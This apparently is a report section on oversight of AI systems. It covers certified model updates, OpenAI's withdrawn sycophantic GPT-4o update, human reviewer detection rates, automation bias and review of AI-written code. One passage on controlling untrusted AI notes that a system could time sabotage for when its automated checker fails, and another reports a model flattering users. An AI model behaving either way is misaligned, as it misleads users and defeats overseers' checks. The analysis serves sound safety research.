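The information that users need may not exist because nobody logged what changed. It may sit in technical files that a doctor never sees, or be too detailed to read during an emergency. Users who were told about every change would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, so that users hear about a change only when it is big enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. They also discuss a more direct remedy, which is to constrain updates so that the model keeps behaving as before wherever users depend on it. In the example above, that would mean accepting a slightly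 less accurate new version if it made fewer unfamiliar errors.

The FDA wants labelling to explain that a device has a plan and may change. Eglovitch reports that, among the plans in Dabek's study that said how users would hear of changes, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use and 33% on a notice in the software. A busy doctor is much more likely to notice a message on the screen than to reread the instructions.

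Updates that differ between hospitals add another complication. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer installs the retrained model only at certain sites, so a nurse who moves from one hospital to another could encounter two versions under the same name.

### Certifying an update before anyone makes it

A proof that a change preserves a model's old performance would make much of the retesting unnecessary. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have developed a method for producing such proofs. It treats each possible version of the model as a point whose coordinates are the model's weights. It then searches for a region around the current version in which every point meets a requirement on the old task, such as an error rate of at most 5%. They call this region a locally invariant domain.

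The team can then train the model in any way and on any data. If the result lies outside the region, the method moves it to the nearest point inside. In the simplest case, the region is a box, which gives each weight its own permitted range. If one weight may lie between 0.98 and 1.03 and training pushes it to 1.08, the method sets it to 1.03. If there are several old tasks, the new version has to lie where all their boxes overlap.

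The largest possible region is too hard to compute exactly, so the method searches for a good one with a simple shape. A region can be safe but too small to be useful. For example, a region containing only the current version would forbid any change. The certificate does not cover how well the model performs on the new task.

The guarantee covers only average performance on the old task. Two versions inside a region certified for a 5% error rate could still disagree on 10% of cases, and an update could move errors to inputs that users find unfamiliar without violating the guarantee. The guarantee is also based on a finite sample of the old task, so the method allows for a small probability that it is wrong. If the old task has changed, for example because the hospital has bought new scanners, the guarantee applies only to the earlier conditions.

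Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs sorted into ten classes (CIFAR-10), hate-speech detection and adapting a model to more languages. It matched or beat methods that offer no guarantee. The tests were standard research tasks, very different from the case of a general-purpose assistant, whose "old task" is everything its users already do with it. The method also needs the old and new versions to have the same structure, so it could not have certified Fibresolve's change to a second network, or a change from one generation of language model to the next.

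### An update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies that release language models change them often and have no regulator's plan to follow. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them, even when that encouraged anger or impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The standard test results looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no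 specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the update.

This is OpenAI's own account, but it is more credible because it is unflattering. An impact analysis of each change would have missed the problem, because the changes caused it in combination. The regression tests missed it because none covered this behaviour. Rolling back the update did work, but users had met the new behaviour without warning, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it.

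A large change in behaviour is easy to detect with a test that measures it. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers in 5% of test conversations before an update and in 25% afterwards. By the formula for comparing two versions, about 36 conversations with each version are enough to detect the difference. Running OpenAI's existing tests more times would probably not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy.

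Engineers can read what changed in conventional software, so the size of a change is a rough guide to how much retesting it needs. With a language model, they have to test it to learn how much its behaviour changed. A policy of testing seemingly minor updates less would therefore have given this update less scrutiny when it needed more.

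## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

An organisation that can't show that an AI component is safe enough often has a person approve each output before anyone uses it. The protection this provides depends on the reviewer's detection rate, the share of errors the reviewer finds. Nuclear engineers were estimating how often people make and miss errors decades before anyone reviewed language model output, and their methods are a useful starting point.

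### How nuclear engineers scored human checking

Risk analysts at American nuclear plants needed probabilities for human errors to use alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. The standard method became the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). An analyst lists the actions in a task, looks up a nominal probability of error for each, and adjusts it for the conditions. The analyst treats a checker as another person who can fail, in this case by missing someone else's mistake.

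*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes a crew responding to a small leak of reactor coolant. Control room staff send an operator to do three tasks on lower levels of the plant, and the nominal chance that he forgets any given task is 1%. The stress of the emergency doubles this, and having to wear protective clothing doubles it again, to 4%.

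These figures look more exact than they are. Bell and Swain explain that most are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty bounds are a matter of judgement. According to a 1980 draft of the handbook, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, plants left many errors out of their reports and never recorded how many opportunities for error there had been, so nobody could calculate an error rate from the reports. Expert estimates were not much better. In one exercise, 12 experts estimated the probabilities of 10 hazardous events, and for one event the highest estimate was 50,000 times the lowest.

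### Why a second checker adds less than expected

The most useful part of THERP for AI review is its treatment of dependence between people. Suppose a checker working alone would miss a share k of errors. If a colleague has already missed an error, THERP puts the chance that this checker misses it too at

a + (1 − a)k

where a is the degree of dependence. Analysts choose among five levels. If each checker alone would miss 10% of errors, the results are:

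| Dependence | a | Second checker misses what the first missed | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

For high dependence, the formula simplifies to (1 + k)/2, which gives (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The second checker then catches fewer than half of the errors the first missed, and more than five times as many errors get past both checkers as the independence formula predicts.

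High dependence is common. Bell and Swain assign it to two operators working together in a control room, and assign low to moderate dependence between those operators and their supervisor. They give no fixed rules for choosing a level, so the analyst studies the situation and judges whether it is closer to no dependence or to complete dependence.

The values of a have no better basis. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them. Analysts have still used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. In eight example pairs of actions, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one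 or two students who failed at both actions, and one of the 100% figures comes from a single student. The experiment also measured how one person's error affects the same person's next action, which may differ from how one person's check affects another's. It shows that a single value is unlikely to suit every pair of actions, but it cannot supply better values for reviewers. In 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a newer model, in which the analyst works out how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

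Evidence from working plants is also thin. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) found that high-hazard industries trust human checks despite little evidence that they work. At a British nuclear operator, checking failures made up a large share of recorded human failures. Two-person checks had become routine and staff paid little attention to them, each person assumed the other would spot any error, and junior staff hesitated to challenge senior ones. Watson and Sides are consultants who offer a framework for improving such checks, so they have an interest in finding fault, but their explanation is plausible. They recommend that the checker work at a different time and place from the original work and use different sources of information.

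Reviewers of AI output usually see the model's answer before they begin their own assessment, often with a fluent explanation of why it is right.

### What gets past the reviewer

The errors that remain after review follow from a short formula:

residual error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a company replaces a model that errs on 10% of outputs with one that errs on 1%, and its reviewers' detection rate falls from 90% to 70%. For 10,000 outputs, at one minute of review each, the figures are:

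| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers find | 900 | 70 |
| Errors that remain | 100 (1%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| Review time for each error found | 11 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |

The output has improved, but review now removes 0.7 percentage points of error instead of 9. A safety calculation that still used the old detection rate of 90% would give a residual error rate of 0.1%, a third of the true rate of 0.3%.

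Detection tends to fall as errors become rarer because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, in a laboratory version of luggage screening. When few images contained a target, the volunteers missed a much larger share of the targets and gave up the search sooner. The same pressures apply to a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct outputs in a row, but reading a report is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to carry over to document review.

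Part of the fall in detection can happen without any loss of ability, because reviewers may raise their threshold for how suspicious an output must look before they flag it. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. The standard model of signal detection treats suspicion as a score with overlapping bell curves for correct and faulty outputs. In that model, an equally able reviewer with a higher threshold would find 70% of errors and wrongly flag about 2% of correct outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the higher threshold misses 20 more errors but avoids about 785 false alarms. This reduces total harm unless a miss does more than about 39 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily could in medicine or aviation. Even then, a manager who counts only complaints about delays will push reviewers towards the higher threshold.

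False alarms can also add errors. With the higher threshold, the reviewer flags about 205 correct outputs. If he rewrites them himself and gets every one wrong, 235 errors remain, compared with 100 without review. When a model is very accurate, review is therefore safer if flagged outputs get a second look before anyone changes them.

### Automation bias and its remedies

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to overlook problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts as well as novices made both kinds of error and that training and instructions had not prevented them.

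*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI. The researchers deliberately put errors into some of the advice given to one group, and that group's diagnoses were less accurate than those of the group given sound advice. The doctors were free to reject the advice, so the trial is good evidence that trained professionals miss a good part of a model's errors when they review its output. But both groups received a model's advice, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

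*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong recommendations. Having a model explain itself is meant to help the reviewer follow its reasoning, but a persuasive explanation may even make a wrong answer harder to reject.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves, for example by asking them to decide before they see the machine's suggestion. This reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its review software based on reviewers' preferences may well choose a less safe one. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a related measure for high-stakes decisions, a field in which reviewers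 justify the decision in their own words.

Deciding before seeing the model's answer also lowers dependence, in THERP's terms, because the reviewer forms a view from the evidence alone. But if forming that view takes ten minutes and reading the model's answer takes one, the organisation loses most of the time it hoped the model would save. It could reserve the slower procedure for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

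### When human review helps

A person can add a good deal to a machine that is more accurate than they are. Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index d′ from signal detection theory, which measures how well somebody tells faulty outputs from correct ones whatever threshold they use:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. If a person and an automated checker use independent evidence, the square of their combined index is the sum of their squared indices.

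In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, people working alone find 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, so their d′ is 0 + 1.645 and their d′² is 2.71. The automated checker has a d′² of 6.25, so it would find about 80% of errors alone at the same false-alarm rate. Together they have a d′² of 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96 and find 91% of errors, so adding the human reviewer cuts the share of errors missed by more than half, from about 20% to 9%.

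This is the best case because it assumes that the person uses all the evidence the checker provides and makes different mistakes from the checker's. Gan and Gan propose testing people with and without the checker, and testing the checker alone. If the combined result falls short of the sum, the person either relies on much the same evidence as the checker or defers to it too readily.

Steyvers and colleagues (2022) found that combining people's and computers' classifications of images could beat either alone. The people and computers classified the images separately, and the researchers then combined their answers with a statistical formula. But a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first loses some of that independence.

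Reviewers can also notice problems that nobody has thought to test for, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Loss of skill after routine use

A reviewer's detection rate depends on skill, which can fade when a machine does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced AI to point out possible adenomas. According to Gan and Gan, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards.

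The study was observational, and Gan and Gan warn that it cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so if fewer patients in the later group had them, the detection rate would have fallen even with equally good doctors. Doctors used to the AI's help may also have looked less carefully on days without it, a habit they could correct faster than a loss of skill. The result is a reason to measure unaided detection, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

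Aviation faced this problem earlier. Gan and Gan report that in simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If the same is true of other work, review skills may be especially vulnerable, because review is almost entirely thinking. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. A reviewer's years of experience may likewise be a poor guide to how well they can check work now. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so.

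Other rules require a set amount of recent practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year.

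### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan explain with a mathematical model why an organisation might let skill decline deliberately. Its staff review work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. Training and practice cost money, and the better the checker is, the less an extra unit of human skill contributes while the checker works. An organisation that minimises its expected costs therefore spends less on skill as the checker improves:

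| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with invented costs, so only the pattern matters. Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during checker failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. Its miss rate is highest at the start of a failure, before retraining has had any effect.

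A regulator could require reviewers to meet a minimum detection rate during any failure of the checker. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help. By the last decision before the training helps, their skill has fallen to 0.9³, or 73%, of its starting level. The organisation therefore has to start with 1/0.73, or 1.37 times, the skill it needs at that point. A promise to train people once the checker breaks would not meet the requirement.

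While the checker is failing, reviewers can recover some of the lost detection by lowering their threshold for flagging an output. In the model, accepting false alarms on 20% of correct outputs instead of 5% raises the weakest group's detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%. The organisation could also delay decisions or suspend the service until the checker works again.

### Planting known errors

All these calculations need a measured detection rate, and ordinary work rarely provides one because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in otherwise verified outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Software testers have long similarly inserted faults into programs to see whether their tests catch them.

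If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Testers can also use the result to estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers found 35 real errors during the test, and real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 35/0.7 = 50 real errors, and about 15 remain. Testers must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every planted error.

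When a team plants errors to estimate how many its reviewers catch, the result depends on which errors it plants. A team that plants wrong dates and misplaced decimal points won't learn how well its reviewers notice a missing incident or a false conclusion. The best errors to plant are probably ones the model has made before, although the team can only draw on those that somebody eventually found.

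Planting errors also makes errors more common, which makes them easier to find. Gan and Gan illustrate the precision of a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases. Reviewers who know that half the cases are faulty will be far more alert than at work, where perhaps 1% are. The index d′ corrects for reviewers changing their threshold for flagging an error, but not for their ending the search sooner when errors are rare. To measure a realistic detection rate, the team has to plant errors during normal work, at close to their natural frequency. At one planted error per 100 outputs, testing reviewers on 100 planted errors takes 10,000 reviews. A department of 50 people who each check 100 outputs a day would finish in two days, while a single reviewer would need 100 working days. The team also needs a dependable way to stop planted errors that reviewers approve from reaching a patient or customer.

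The same method could test reviewers who look for deliberate sabotage by an AI system. Some proposals for controlling untrusted AI have a weaker, trusted model pick out suspicious outputs for people to audit, and assume that an audit always reveals an attack. Gan and Gan would replace that assumption with a detection rate measured on the attacks that researchers already create for their tests. An average rate isn't enough, because an AI system that can choose when to attack could wait until the automated checker fails.

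### What the European Union's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

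Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second checker who relies heavily on the first adds much less protection.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

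Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they are competent enough to work without an automated check when one is unavailable. The Act also sets no minimum rate at which overseers must detect errors. A hospital could appoint qualified doctors, train them about automation bias and give them authority to overrule the system, and still not know whether they catch 90% of its errors or 20%.

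### Review that exists only on paper

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally supervises a system but can't exercise independent judgement in practice. The reviewer may lack the time, expertise, evidence or authority. For example, a reviewer who has to approve 600 outputs in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. If reading the documents behind each output takes five minutes, the oversight is fictional however conscientious the reviewer is.

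Kasneci and Kasneci's article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such arrangements are. But simple arithmetic supports its central point, that a recorded review may be very weak evidence of control. If a model errs on 1% of outputs, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and has a 37% chance of finding no errors in a batch of 100. For an error-free batch, someone who approves everything without reading it produces the same log. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore warn against taking a high approval rate as a sign of either a good model or careless review.

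One proposal is to track the average review time per case, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many planted errors they find. Planted errors are the most informative measure. A reviewer who normally finds 70% of errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about once in 400 tests, so even a handful can reveal that a reviewer has stopped reading. Review time is easier to collect but also easier to misread, because an expert may need less time than a novice and a slow reviewer may have been doing something else.

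Kasneci and Kasneci also want organisations to set a minimum review time for critical decisions, give reviewers the original evidence, and protect people who slow the work down. This protection may be the hardest to arrange. A careful reviewer of an accurate model will spend hours for each error found and raise many false alarms, which can look like poor performance to a manager.

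## Review gates when AI writes the changes

In many software companies an AI component now writes the change, and a person decides whether to approve it. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. This is the same kind of review gate as the safety engineer's approval at the chemical plant, but the AI can write changes much faster than anyone can read them.

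In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic sells Claude and produced these figures itself. It acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. Earlier figures from elsewhere are lower. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of about 30% by Microsoft's chief executive in April 2025, and a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from US developers on GitHub.

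### How a review queue grows

Suppose a reviewer spends 48 minutes on each change, so she can review 10 a day, and she receives 5. If AI tools multiply her colleagues' output by 2.09, she receives 10.45 a day, which is 0.45 more than she can review, and after 100 working days 45 changes are waiting. The queue keeps growing until she spends less time on each change, someone else reviews some of them, or some are merged without review.

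Delays become serious even before that point. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random times and reviews vary in length. If λ changes arrive per day and the reviewer can handle μ, a change takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) days from submission to approval. With μ = 10, the average is a fifth of a day at 5 arrivals per day, a full day at 9, and ten days at 9.9. To keep the average at a fifth of a day with 10.45 arrivals, she would have to handle 15.45 changes a day, which leaves 31 minutes for each.

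*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

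| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were 310 afterwards. Based on these percentages, reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they did more work in total. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

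The company's overall delays came down because fewer changes went through the human review queue, not because reviewing got faster. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

Review is less consistent in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. For people who run whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when counting only repositories active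 throughout.

### What flat revert rates can show

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after the mandate, according to He and colleagues. They also found that within a week of merging an AI-written change, its author opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. Those authors seem to have been busier in general, not just with fixes.

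A steady revert rate is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about how many defects reached users, because a revert happens only if somebody notices the defect, traces it to a change and chooses to undo it. Suppose 2% of merged changes contain a serious defect and developers revert 20% of those, for a revert rate of 0.4%. If the defective share rises to 3%, but developers more often ask an agent for a quick repair and revert only 13% of the defective changes, the revert rate is still about 0.4%.

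The defect rate per change also doesn't show how many failures users experience each month. If that rate stays constant, 3.1 times as many changes bring 3.1 times as many defects. The merge rate is even harder to interpret because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. He et al. warn that these short-term measures miss incidents and maintainability, and that developers may have used AI for the safer changes.

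### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website and app went down for nearly six hours, one of several outages around that time. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note described a "trend of incidents" with characteristics including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius". Blast radius is how much of a system one failure can affect. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Fortune (2026) reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

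Amazon disputes this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to systems that let a user error have "broader impact than it should have", and calls reports of new approval requirements false. According to Gizmodo, it similarly described an earlier outage involving its coding assistant Kiro as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

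Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in its version, but the two accounts are partly compatible. An engineer who acts on bad advice from an AI tool makes an AI-assisted change that may contain no AI-written code. A gate that applied only to AI-written code would let that change through. The accounts contradict each other on the sign-off rule, and only Amazon's internal records could settle which is right. In both accounts, one mistake spread too far, which is a reason to limit the reach of every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

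This kind of sign-off rule would also leave the reviewing to the smallest group. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight junior engineers who each submit two changes a day. At 48 minutes per review, each senior engineer would spend 6.4 hours a day on sign-offs, or 12.8 hours if AI doubled the juniors' output.

### How many defects reviewers find

The largest set of detection rates is for AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the change that introduced each one, without mentioning that it contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found later. In its top five comments, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs caught before merging and 64.2% of those found later, or 71.9%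 overall. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, identified 47.7% overall.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best AI reviewer together catch 82.1%. Neither figure measures how well people detect bugs, because the benchmark was built with equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. The 82.1% is the caught half plus the 64.2% of the missed half that the AI reviewer found. The 64.2% is the most useful number because those bugs had already got past whatever review the projects had, though the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found.

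Results were up to 25.5% worse on private code from one large company, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, and somebody has to decide which matter. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people.

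Much of the code in that benchmark dates from before AI agents. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Sami (2025) examined 2,315 pieces of code that GPT models had written in real conversations with developers, and found 56 vulnerabilities using automatic scanners and manual inspection. Three newer models detected between 44 and 46 of them, or about 80%. The true detection rate is probably lower, because the 56 exclude any vulnerabilities that Sami's search missed. Sami also observes that this code was about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code written by developers.

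AI reviewers find planted bugs less reliably when they need knowledge that is not in the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), each test used five short Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug in every run, including a mistake in the leap-year rule for century years. When a bug depended on knowledge of a particular business or technical field, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate rates. In all five runs, the reviewer questioned the sorting instead and declared the implementation correct.

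Experiments with human reviewers have measured how they behave more than how many faults they catch. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed human-written code with and without a label saying that AI had written it. The participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements gave no sign of a more thorough inspection. The researchers planted faults but did not score whether anyone found them.

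*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines 71 cases in which people supervised coding agents and the code contained a silent defect, one that produces no error message. In one task, the code mishandled refunds, which a participant could expose by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance came to zero. Some participants failed to correct a defect even after seeing evidence of it, although oversight improved in the second round. A company that wants to know how often its own reviewers catch defects will therefore probably have to plant some itself.

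### Reviews before AI and the Microsoft 365 outage

Human reviewers did not examine all human-written code carefully either. At the company He and colleagues studied, 61% of pull requests received no written human comment before the mandate, and reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but there is no way to tell from the records. Reviewers also spend much of their effort on maintainability rather than failures. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cite an earlier classification in which 77% of the issues reviewers found concerned maintainability and only 23% concerned what the code did.

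On 12 November 2026 an outage cut most affected Microsoft 365 users off from their email for almost 24 hours. According to the company's explanation, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a fix in July had introduced a defect into the software of its network gateway servers. Microsoft released the fix worldwide in stages over several weeks, and it then caused no trouble for more than three months. Load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines with fewer processor cores. Then a routine transfer of Teams traffic added load while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was offline.

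More than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. The usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools as a cause in its post-incident report. The press accounts don't describe who reviewed the July fix or how. The outage is therefore better evidence about tests, staged release and rollback than about reviewers, though any review that took place did not stop the defect.

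### Alternatives to reading every change in full

The simplest measure is to make agents submit **smaller changes**. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of an AI reviewer catching a bug fell by 41% when the change was one standard deviation longer on a logarithmic scale. That would lower a detection rate of 72% to about 60%. Changes that mixed source code, tests and settings were also harder to review. Teams would have to enforce a size limit, because AI-assisted changes at He's company grew longer. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total number of lines, and a reviewer who sees one part at a time may miss a fault in how the parts fit together.

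**Risk-tiered approval** saves more time. Suppose the reviewer with 10.45 changes a day lets the least risky 60% through on automated checks alone, gives the next 30% her usual 48 minutes each, and gives the riskiest 10% twice as long, 96 minutes each. Her reviews take about 250 minutes, just over half her day.

Whether tiered review makes the system safer depends on how well the changes are sorted. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 dangerous defects. A hurried reviewer who reads every change might find 10 of the defects. A reviewer who reads only some tiers, and has enough time, might find 70% of the defects in those tiers. She would then find more than the hurried reviewer only if the sorting put at least 15 of the 20 defects in the tiers she reads.

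The team should sort changes by what they can affect, such as payments, permissions or the deletion of data. Length is a poor guide because a one-line change can disable a safety limit. The author's description is also a poor guide, since Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions. The team can also audit a random sample of the lowest tier. If auditors find no dangerous defects in 300 changes, the zero-failure rule supports a rate of dangerous defects below 1%, assuming the auditors would have recognised one. This is modest assurance for a company that merges thousands of changes a month.

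He and colleagues report that the company introduced automatic approval late in their study, but did not measure its effect on defects. They recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and monitoring which code people no longer read.

**Automated tests** give a reviewer stronger evidence than the author's explanation of a change. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked AI reviewers to judge whether patches from coding agents solved the stated problem. Organised but unchecked evidence made the reviewers reject more bad patches but also more good ones. With results from the official tests, five of six reviewers got better at both rejecting bad patches and accepting good ones, and two judged all 122 patches in the final comparison correctly.

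A real project has no official tests for an unsolved problem, so Guo and colleagues also tried generated tests that first had to fail on the old code. This requirement is sensible because a test that already passes on the old code provides no evidence that the repair worked. However, an agent that misunderstands the request may still write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

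**AI reviewers** cost little compared with people. In Yang's study, a review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Adding AI review to human review could catch many of the bugs that people miss, but replacing human review would let some bugs through, since Opus 5 missed about a fifth of those that human reviewers had caught. An AI author and an AI reviewer may also make the same mistake.

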